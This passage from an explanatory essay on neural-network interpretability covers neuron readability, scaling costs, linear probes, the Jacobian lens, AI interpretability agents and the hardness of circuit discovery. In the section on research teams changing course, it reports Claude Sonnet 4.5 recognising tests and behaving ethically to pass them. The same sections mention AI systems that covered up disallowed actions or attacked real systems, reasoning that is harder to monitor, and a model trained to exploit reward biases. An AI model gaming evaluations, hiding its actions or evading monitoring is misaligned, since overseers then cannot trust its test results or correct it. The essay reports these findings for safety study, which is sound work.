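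That is good evidence that a shortage of neurons needn't produce a tangle, at least in image classifiers. It is weaker evidence about what happened in the original, since the architecture changed. Cammarata therefore also retrained the old architecture and followed its least legible neurons during training. They seemed to extend from what they already detected to related things, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated.

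A neuron that responds to several things is not proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as in the mixed converter, which has exactly as many neurons as jobs.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. A neuron there can have a positive or a negative activation, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately:

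| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects a different model, better tools and a different standard, so it doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have become. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines.

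Even a small remainder can be many units. In a model with a million neurons and two million poles, 2 to 4 per cent would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

### What the critics dispute

The essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* relays three of the objections in MIT Technology Review's report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches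 the word "readable" too far.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far and that the work was not a full solution. Cammarata also conceded that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

That concession matters more to the argument about modules than the exact percentage does. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right if one is about computation and the other is about units. In the random network, where each of the million parts has ten connections, someone could label every part and still be unable to explain the state of one without considering most of the others.

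Potts's complaint has lost some of its force since, because Goodfire published a technical study three weeks later.

### Testing the descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first tested how many of its neurons matter at once by keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and setting the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. By the rough rule that loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a model trained with about 56 per cent of the compute would have the same loss. The increase is meaningful, but much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for an autoencoder.

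They then looked at what each neuron does in context by tracing, for individual firings, which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings with similar traces into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, and the others had only a few.

This is the most useful result for an analyst worried about connections. A neuron may have links to thousands of others, but if those links act in two or three recurring patterns, the analyst can describe the patterns. This would satisfy the third premise of the argument for modules, which requires only that interactions be few or easy to summarise.

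AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. Putting these guesses in place of the real values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.
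- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. A neuron that responds only to Denver would pass with the description "Colorado", since random text seldom mentions either. The second test is much better evidence because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model. But it covers one neuron at a time, and explaining the network would require replacing many neurons with their descriptions at once. Small errors could then compound from layer to layer, as they did with transcoders trained on the original activations.

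Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines in their work on circuits. These baselines test whether neurons are better units of analysis than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would test whether tidy descriptions reflect anything the network has learned. After the dead-salmon results, it is hard to be confident without both controls.

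Descriptions of neurons can also miss rare meanings. One neuron in the study usually relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, so a description that omits tornadoes will almost always be accurate. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the study but notes that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Descriptions that fit ordinary text may be least reliable in those situations.

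### What a neuron adds, and what decides when

An account of when a neuron fires can miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that raises the probability of the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John, even though its effect on the output is simple. Lange and colleagues had found the same gap between inputs and effects in small digit classifiers.

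Most neurons in the study look clean when judged by their outputs. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so an analyst doesn't have to learn a new set of meanings for every layer.

To make the model get a fact wrong, however, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and the researchers conclude that facts are spread out but still readable.

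This is encouraging about individual units, but the connections between them still need explaining. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain why the model names John as the author of the Gospel. That also requires knowing which other neurons activated it, and which other paths would have produced the same word without it. Combinations of neurons can also hold far more than single neurons can, so a description of every neuron could still leave out much of what the model knows.

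Readable neurons have uses that don't require an account of how they work together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

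### How the numbers grow

The figures from Tigges and colleagues on how many neurons matter at once come from one model, so they can't show how that number changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

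In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

The next table compares these increases with the increase in the models' advertised sizes. The last column is the square of the one before it, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

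| Family | Increase in size | Increase in neurons per token | Increase in pairs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 20.5-fold | 420-fold |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 6.1-fold | 37-fold |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 2.3-fold | 5-fold |
| Granite, 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons in use grows more slowly than the model, so reading each one meets the requirement that the work grow no faster than the model. Checking every pair of these neurons meets the requirement in OLMo and Granite but not in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which cover the widest ranges of size.

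Nobody needs to check every pair if only a few connections matter for each neuron. For the largest Gemma 3 model, at one check per second, a single token would take:

| Connections that matter per neuron | Checks for one token | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 million | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 286 million | 9 years |
| Every pair | 41 billion | 1,300 years |

Whether understanding has scaled therefore depends on how many connections matter for each neuron, which inneratom-ai did not set out to measure, and on whether that number stays roughly constant as models grow. If it stays near ten, the work grows with the number of neurons in use, and readable neurons could be enough without modules. If it rises into the thousands, most of the work remains even after every neuron is labelled, and analysts would need some way to summarise whole groups of neurons, which would again be a reason to want modules.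 The modes that Tigges and colleagues found point towards the first possibility, but only in one model.

Work on circuits also gives it some support. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. But a sparse circuit for one behaviour is easier to find than a sparse account of a whole token, because researchers who choose the behaviour first can ignore all connections not involved in it, as researchers did with the string-closing circuit.

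The weak form of the claim requires sparse use, and more than a fifth of the neurons is not a small share. VPD needed only 2.1 per cent of its parts, but its loss rose by more than 8 per cent, so that figure isn't comparable with the share of neurons. Mixture-of-experts models do better by this measure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested can stay within the same limit on 12 per cent of its active neurons when inneratom-ai includes an always-on expert that the original test left untouched.

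Expert neurons may look selective partly because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

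### Interference in the shared stream

Neurons in different layers connect only through the shared residual stream. One neuron adds its output to the stream along a fixed direction, and a later one reads the stream along another. If we ignore attention and rescaling, the strength of their connection depends on how much the two directions overlap, and with many more neurons than coordinates these overlaps can't all be zero. Each neuron is therefore connected, at least weakly, to nearly every neuron in the layers before it.

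Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks this is where the compression happens. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that VPD found fewer live parts than neurons in the MLPs of the model it decomposed. If Linsefors is right, the connections between neurons are entangled even though the neurons themselves are not.

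By a rough calculation, the crowding could produce more interference than signal. In a stream with 5,000 coordinates, two random directions overlap by about 0.014 (1 divided by the square root of 5,000), which is negligible for one pair. But if 5,000 neurons write with equal strength in random directions, their stray contributions to a later neuron typically add up to about 1, as much as one neuron aimed straight at it would contribute. With 140,000 neurons, about half of what the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token, the stray total would be more than 5.

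A network like that would hardly work, so training must arrange the directions better than chance, keep most activations weak, or make later layers ignore small disturbances. There is some evidence that later layers do this. Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* tests whether GPT-2 corrects for interference. Small changes to a real activation left the output almost unchanged (a plateau). Changes towards a feature began to affect the output at a smaller size than changes in a random direction, at least under one definition of a feature. Both results fit error correction, but a plateau could have other causes, and Linsefors doubts that error correction is worth the resources a network would need for it.

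Plateaus would make an analyst's work much easier, because an explanation can leave out thousands of weak inputs if small shifts in them don't change a neuron's effect on the output. The analyst would still have to find out which inputs those are, and couldn't tell from the weights alone, because a small overlap may be interference or a weak connection that the model uses. The plateaus would also have to withstand more interference as the number of neurons in use grows, and that number rises twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

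## What can be learned about a network without taking it apart?

Researchers who favour partial understanding argue that an analyst can answer many practical questions about a network without dividing it into parts or explaining how the parts interact. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model can distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. A complete account of the model's neurons and their connections would answer this, but a single number read from a middle layer might be enough.

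### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. Researchers collect inputs with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations, x, at one layer. They then learn a weight for each coordinate:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + constant

A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. In logistic regression, a common training method, the probability of the first label is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), and training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler kind of probe uses the difference between the two labels' average activations as its weights, and neither kind changes the network.

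Probes take so little compute that they can run on every token, which makes them attractive as monitors. *Monitoring concepts*, an entry in a survey of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers do this and related work, including probes for strategic deception.

A probe can be perfectly accurate without identifying a separable part of the network. In the mixed converter, a query of 10 kilometres sets the two neurons to 10 and 10, while 10 kilograms sets them to 10 and −10. A probe that reads only the second neuron distinguishes distances from masses every time. But setting that neuron to zero breaks both conversions, so the direction that best distinguishes the two jobs is not specific to either one.

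In a real model, much of what a probe picks up may also have little effect on the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using 90 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, such as working out that a description refers to China. They built a probe of the simpler kind for each intermediate concept, using other prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Then they swapped the direction for China with the direction for, say, France, and checked whether the model gave the right answer for France.

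They also split each probe into two components. One combined a few directions tied to words the model might go on to say, and typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. The other was everything left over.

| Component exchanged | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Tied to words | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

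A classifier can probably read the larger component just as easily, so an analyst could not tell from accuracy alone which component the model uses. Even the successful exchanges leave most of the computation unexplained. They locate a representation of China that affects the answer, but they don't show how the model identified the country or which neurons then retrieved the fact.

### The Jacobian lens

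Someone has to choose a probe's concept in advance and find labelled examples of it. The Jacobian lens, which supplied the word directions in that experiment, needs no labels because it uses the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a token and a middle layer.
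2. Calculate how much a tiny change in each coordinate of the residual stream there would change each coordinate of the stream at the final layer, for that token and the later ones. These rates of change are derivatives, and a table of them is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the matrices over many tokens and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
4. To read an activation, h, multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

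If U stands for the table of weights in that final step, then

token scores = U × rescale(J × h)

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Suppose the derivative of the score for "spider" along some direction is 3 on one prompt, 1 on another and −1 on a third, for an average of 1. If we ignore rescaling, an activation that extends 4 units in that direction gets 4 points for "spider", even on the third prompt, where a small push in that direction lowers the word's score.

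Gurnee and colleagues average to separate the model's general disposition to output a word from how it uses that word on one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the final step directly to the middle layer. This works reasonably well in late layers but produces little useful output in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout at middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions at every token, without changing the rest of the activation, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement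 became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might have worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes the answer.

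Modules help an analyst partly because they let the analyst stop tracing at a signal with a known meaning. The "spider" direction is such a signal, and the researchers found it without finding any module. So an analyst could study how the model gets from spiders to eight legs without first working out how it got from webs to spiders.

The same signal can also serve several purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in a network's internal signals on prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the answers changed to match. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They compare these signals to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, a shared hub through which specialised and otherwise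 isolated processors exchange information. They found much of the behaviour expected of the hub, but no obviously separable processors. A dense network may therefore provide some of the summaries that an analyst would otherwise want modules to provide.

### What the lens misses

A trace can stop at a summary only if the summary captures most of what passes through. At any layer, the few word directions in use accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The remainder includes information that the model uses. In one test, Claude continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines at roughly the right column. No numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the readout,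 and the same swap changed the answer.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting how the model does the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that didn't name the language they were written in, and the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often whatever task they set. With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

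A monitor based on the lens could therefore miss a fact the model is using, or report one that has no effect on what the model does next. The basic version of the lens also works only for concepts that have a single token.

*J-Lens*, an attempt outside Anthropic to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. The Jacobian lens also did worse in further tests, including one that used more data. But these models are far smaller and older than Claude, so the result is more a reason for caution about where the method works than evidence against the results on Claude.

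In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some tokens produce very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average, so the J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In the "spider" example, discarding the third prompt would raise the average derivative from 1 to 2. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and adopts a change from *R-Lens* to how derivatives are calculated, which gives clearer readouts in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, though they present the work as preliminary. It is still one matrix per layer, so it improves the list of concepts without explaining how the model computes them.

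### Two research teams change course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. In its new approach, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it (a proxy task), and tries the simplest methods first.

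Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored an unexpected 0 per cent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey derived a direction for this recognition from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

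Lindsey's team did this with a very incomplete understanding of how Sonnet recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders, into which the field had put years of work, did no better than the simple direction. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the subtraction removed only part of the problem. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that such an intervention can have side effects that look like the behaviour it was meant to reveal. But the result was enough to show that the original 0 per cent was misleading.

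DeepMind made the change partly out of urgency. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five. They also say that newer models behave in ways more worth studying, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested.

Other reasons concern the failure of decomposition itself. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own included, and listed several obstacles:

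- Networks use superposition, including across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers remove a part, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly act over many turns and use outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain.
- Inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the frontier.

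According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a discussion of the interview, quotes Nanda as saying the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain models fully by decomposing them, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now puts more weight on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey points to models' increasing use of unwritten reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its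 reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know why.

These are good reasons to want results soon, but they don't show whether modules are required. A team could stop working on decomposition even if it believed the work would succeed in twenty years. Only evidence that decomposition fails is relevant, and DeepMind's list contains more of it than the concerns Lindsey describes.

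Even that list only partly supports the case for modules. Modules might help with superposition if they kept unrelated features apart, and with compensation if the part that takes over sat in the same module as the part it replaces. They would help less with long chains of actions, which would be laborious to explain in any network. The cost of inherently interpretable models is as much an objection to training networks for modularity as a reason to want modules. The list also predates VPD and Goodfire's study of neurons, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that ambitious methods would work with more time. The strong form of the claim predicts that analysts will struggle with ordinary networks, but so does the simpler explanation that their tools are immature.

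The successes of partial understanding aren't evidence against the strong form either. The lens runs on large models and is modest in size. For a residual stream with d coordinates, it adds d² numbers per layer, while a standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights. But scaling also requires an analyst to explain a steady share of what the model does, and partial methods mostly aren't meant to do that. In one respect the lens even relies on something like sparse use, because no more than about 25 words are meaningfully active at once, and a list of thousands would be very hard to interpret.

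### Does decomposition give more assurance?

Critics of the new direction fear that researchers will pursue measurable tasks instead of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability by how well it competes with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever performed best, even if it explained very little. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before the theories existed.

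Those who continue with decomposition can object more specifically that a readout's success on tested inputs gives no assurance about untested ones. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of DeepMind's post, raises a related concern about how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

The mixed converter supports the objection. The probe on its second neuron is always right when people fill in one field at a time. If someone enters 10 kilometres and 4 kilograms together, the neuron's value is 6 and the probe detects only a distance, although the converter is also converting a mass. An analyst who had split the weights into the two jobs would have correctly predicted both outputs, 6.2 miles and 8.8 pounds.

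But the advantage depends on how complete the decomposition is. In the converter with three jobs and two neurons, an analyst who had studied only single queries might label one direction "converts distances". From that label, the analyst would predict 6.2 miles for 10 kilometres and 10 kilograms entered together, but the converter gives 3.1 because the jobs interfere. The analyst could foresee this only by calculating how the three directions overlap. Because the weights are the same for every input, a full decomposition also applies to untested inputs, but a partial one does so only if what it leaves out stays unimportant.

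Nobody has a full decomposition of a large model, and the partial ones have failed in much the same way as readouts. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed on prompts unlike those used to find them. VPD's estimates of which parts are unimportant also come from a sample of text, and a determined adversary could ruin the model's output by removing those parts.

A good overall score doesn't rule out large omissions. Bushnaq points out that a sparse autoencoder could capture half of a model's features, or even a tenth, while raising the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The missing features could include the ones that matter on an unusual input.

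Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind tested one version of the claim that decomposition generalises better. They expected probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of input, because each feature was supposed to have a clear meaning. For the most part, the sparse-autoencoder probes did not work better. This was a fairly direct test of the claim, and the result is evidence against it, though it covers only one method of decomposition.

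The best evidence for taking a network apart is the bracket circuit in a weight-sparse model, which Gao and colleagues used to predict correctly that the complete model would make errors on long lists. A probe for nesting depth could have been accurate on short lists without revealing this problem. An explanation of the mechanism can therefore apply to inputs beyond those used to find it, at least for a simple behaviour in a small model.

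Random testing can't easily fill the gap for either approach. If a harmful behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 3 million prompts. Researchers therefore have to look for unusual inputs deliberately. testingthewaters suggests testing with nonsense text, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself, and asks whether an explanation predicts behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. testingthewaters was responding to Goodfire's descriptions of neurons, but the same tests would suit a probe or a lens.

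Decomposition has a clearer advantage over probes when nobody knows what to look for. DeepMind's team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good at finding unexpected things, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. Once researchers have a definite question, building a dataset for it works better. The Jacobian lens can also find unexpected things. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of systems that score AI answers, its readout included "reward" and "bias". Anthropic's *Global workspace* also reports that "ERROR" appeared while Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out.

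## Could AI analysts make modules unnecessary?

The argument for modules assumes an analyst who can hold only a few things in mind at once. Shah's estimate of ten person-years for one image classifier also assumed human labour. An AI analyst can consider far more parts at once, and developers can run many copies of it.

AI analysts can handle larger networks, but the number of pairs to check still grows with the square of the number of parts. At one check per second, a single analyst would need nearly 16,000 years to check every pair among a million parts, while a million analysts working in parallel would need less than six days. With a billion parts, the same million analysts would need about 16,000 years. A machine that can analyze 1,000 parts at once can also work with modules of that size without dividing them further. But as the network grows, the machine still needs modules or some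 other way to avoid checking most of the pairs.

### What agents can explain so far

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 84 small transformers with known circuits. Software turned a short program into the weights of each transformer. One such program tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Further training then made the weights look more like an ordinary network's.

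The researchers told the agent where the circuit was and asked what each part did. The agent examined one part at a time, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by intervening on that part. If the test failed, the agent could revise its proposal, up to three attempts.

| Model running the agent | Roles labelled correctly | Tasks identified correctly | Code that ran without error | Cost per circuit |
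|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | run on own hardware |

The agent chose from only five labels, and always picking the most common one would have been right 44 per cent of the time. Its written descriptions did worse, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale where a partly correct description earns 0.5. The circuits also averaged fewer than two parts. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted what they had observed, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that crashed.

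Khan and colleagues then tested the AI analysts on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight parts correctly and two partly, while Gemini, the best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, got only one fully right. Gemini often assumed that a part caused the answer because its activity correlated with the answer. Claude avoided this mistake when one attention head seemed to carry the third number. Removing the head had no effect, so Claude proposed that it was a backup and confirmed this by removing it together with two others.

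At Claude's prices, the agent cost about $0.90 per part. A million parts would cost $900,000, less than half of Shah's $2.5 million for one image classifier. But that covers only testing each part separately, and the backup head shows why this may not be enough. Testing every pair among a million parts, at the same price per pair, would cost about $450 billion.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested an agent on larger circuits, with up to 64 attention heads, that human researchers had already explained. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones but didn't consistently match them. The same model did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

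Agreement with published work was a poor measure of success. Claude could recite at least one of the six circuits from memory, including the head numbers. When Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results, its accuracy on that circuit fell, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 new examples.

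Newer models have replaced all of these, so the success rates probably understate what agents can now do. But a better agent may not gain much from looking inside a network. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have given agents no clear advantage, and that agents can also work from behaviour alone. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

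### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Some limits apply to any analyst, however fast. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find a sufficient circuit, a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. They asked whether any method could always do much better than testing every subset.

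For most versions of the problem, the answer is almost certainly no. The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose we want to know whether a large group of people includes four who all know one another. We build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. The input switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons for both people are on, and the output fires only if at least six pair neurons do. We then look for a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons or fewer. The input and output take up two, leaving at most ten for people and pairs. Six pairs involve at least four people, so the ten must be six pairs and four people, and four people form six pairs only if they all know one another. A method that could quickly find small circuits in every network could therefore also quickly find groups of mutual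 acquaintances of any size, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

The network in this proof has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Each result depends on an unproved assumption:

| Task | Result | Assumption that makes it intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small sufficient circuit for one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find one that works for every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP |
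| Find one when depth, weights and circuit size are all small | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Count the sufficient circuits for one input | #P-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Fast method exists | None needed |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. The condition FPT ≠ W[1] means that some problems stay hard even when a chosen quantity, such as the size of the circuit, is small.

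If P ≠ NP, that rules out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size, but an analyst may still find one much faster than trying every subset. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps for n neurons would need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 neurons. That is still far too many to be practical, but trying every subset would take about 10^3,010.

Finding a circuit that works for every input belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder than NP, although this conclusion requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test inputs can fail on other inputs, as Drori's pronoun circuits did.

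These results give a reason to want modules that is unrelated to human memory. An analyst can try every subset of neurons if the network is small enough. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 subsets, but if it divides into 50 modules of 20, each module has about a million, for a total of 52 million. The work then grows in proportion to the number of modules of this size. However, the analyst must know what signals each module should send out, and the circuits found this way may not add up to the smallest one for the whole network.

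### Why trained networks may be easier

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network. But training produces only some networks, and there is no reason to expect it to encode a puzzle about acquaintances in their weights. Programs called SAT solvers often solve large practical examples of NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a circuit on one input into a form these programs accept.

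An analyst may not need the smallest circuit either. The last row of the table describes a more modest goal, a sufficient circuit with at least one essential neuron, meaning one whose removal would make the circuit insufficient. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons from the network in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and, in any interesting case, the empty one doesn't, so some removal must turn the output from right to wrong. An analyst can find such a removal among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient, and the neuron removed next is essential to it. The rest of the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing.

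Adolfi and colleagues think existing search methods succeed mainly at this easier task, which would explain why their circuits often contain unnecessary parts. They accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the harder tasks easy, but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is mostly failures of existing methods, so it doesn't show whether the problem is hard or the methods are poor. They also prove their results only for circuits whose output matches the network's exactly, and leave open whether accepting a close match would make the problem easier.

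### Proving that an explanation is right

An AI analyst could produce an explanation that nobody has time to read. People might still trust it if a simple program could check a proof based on it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried proofs of this kind on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Each proof was a calculation that guaranteed a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

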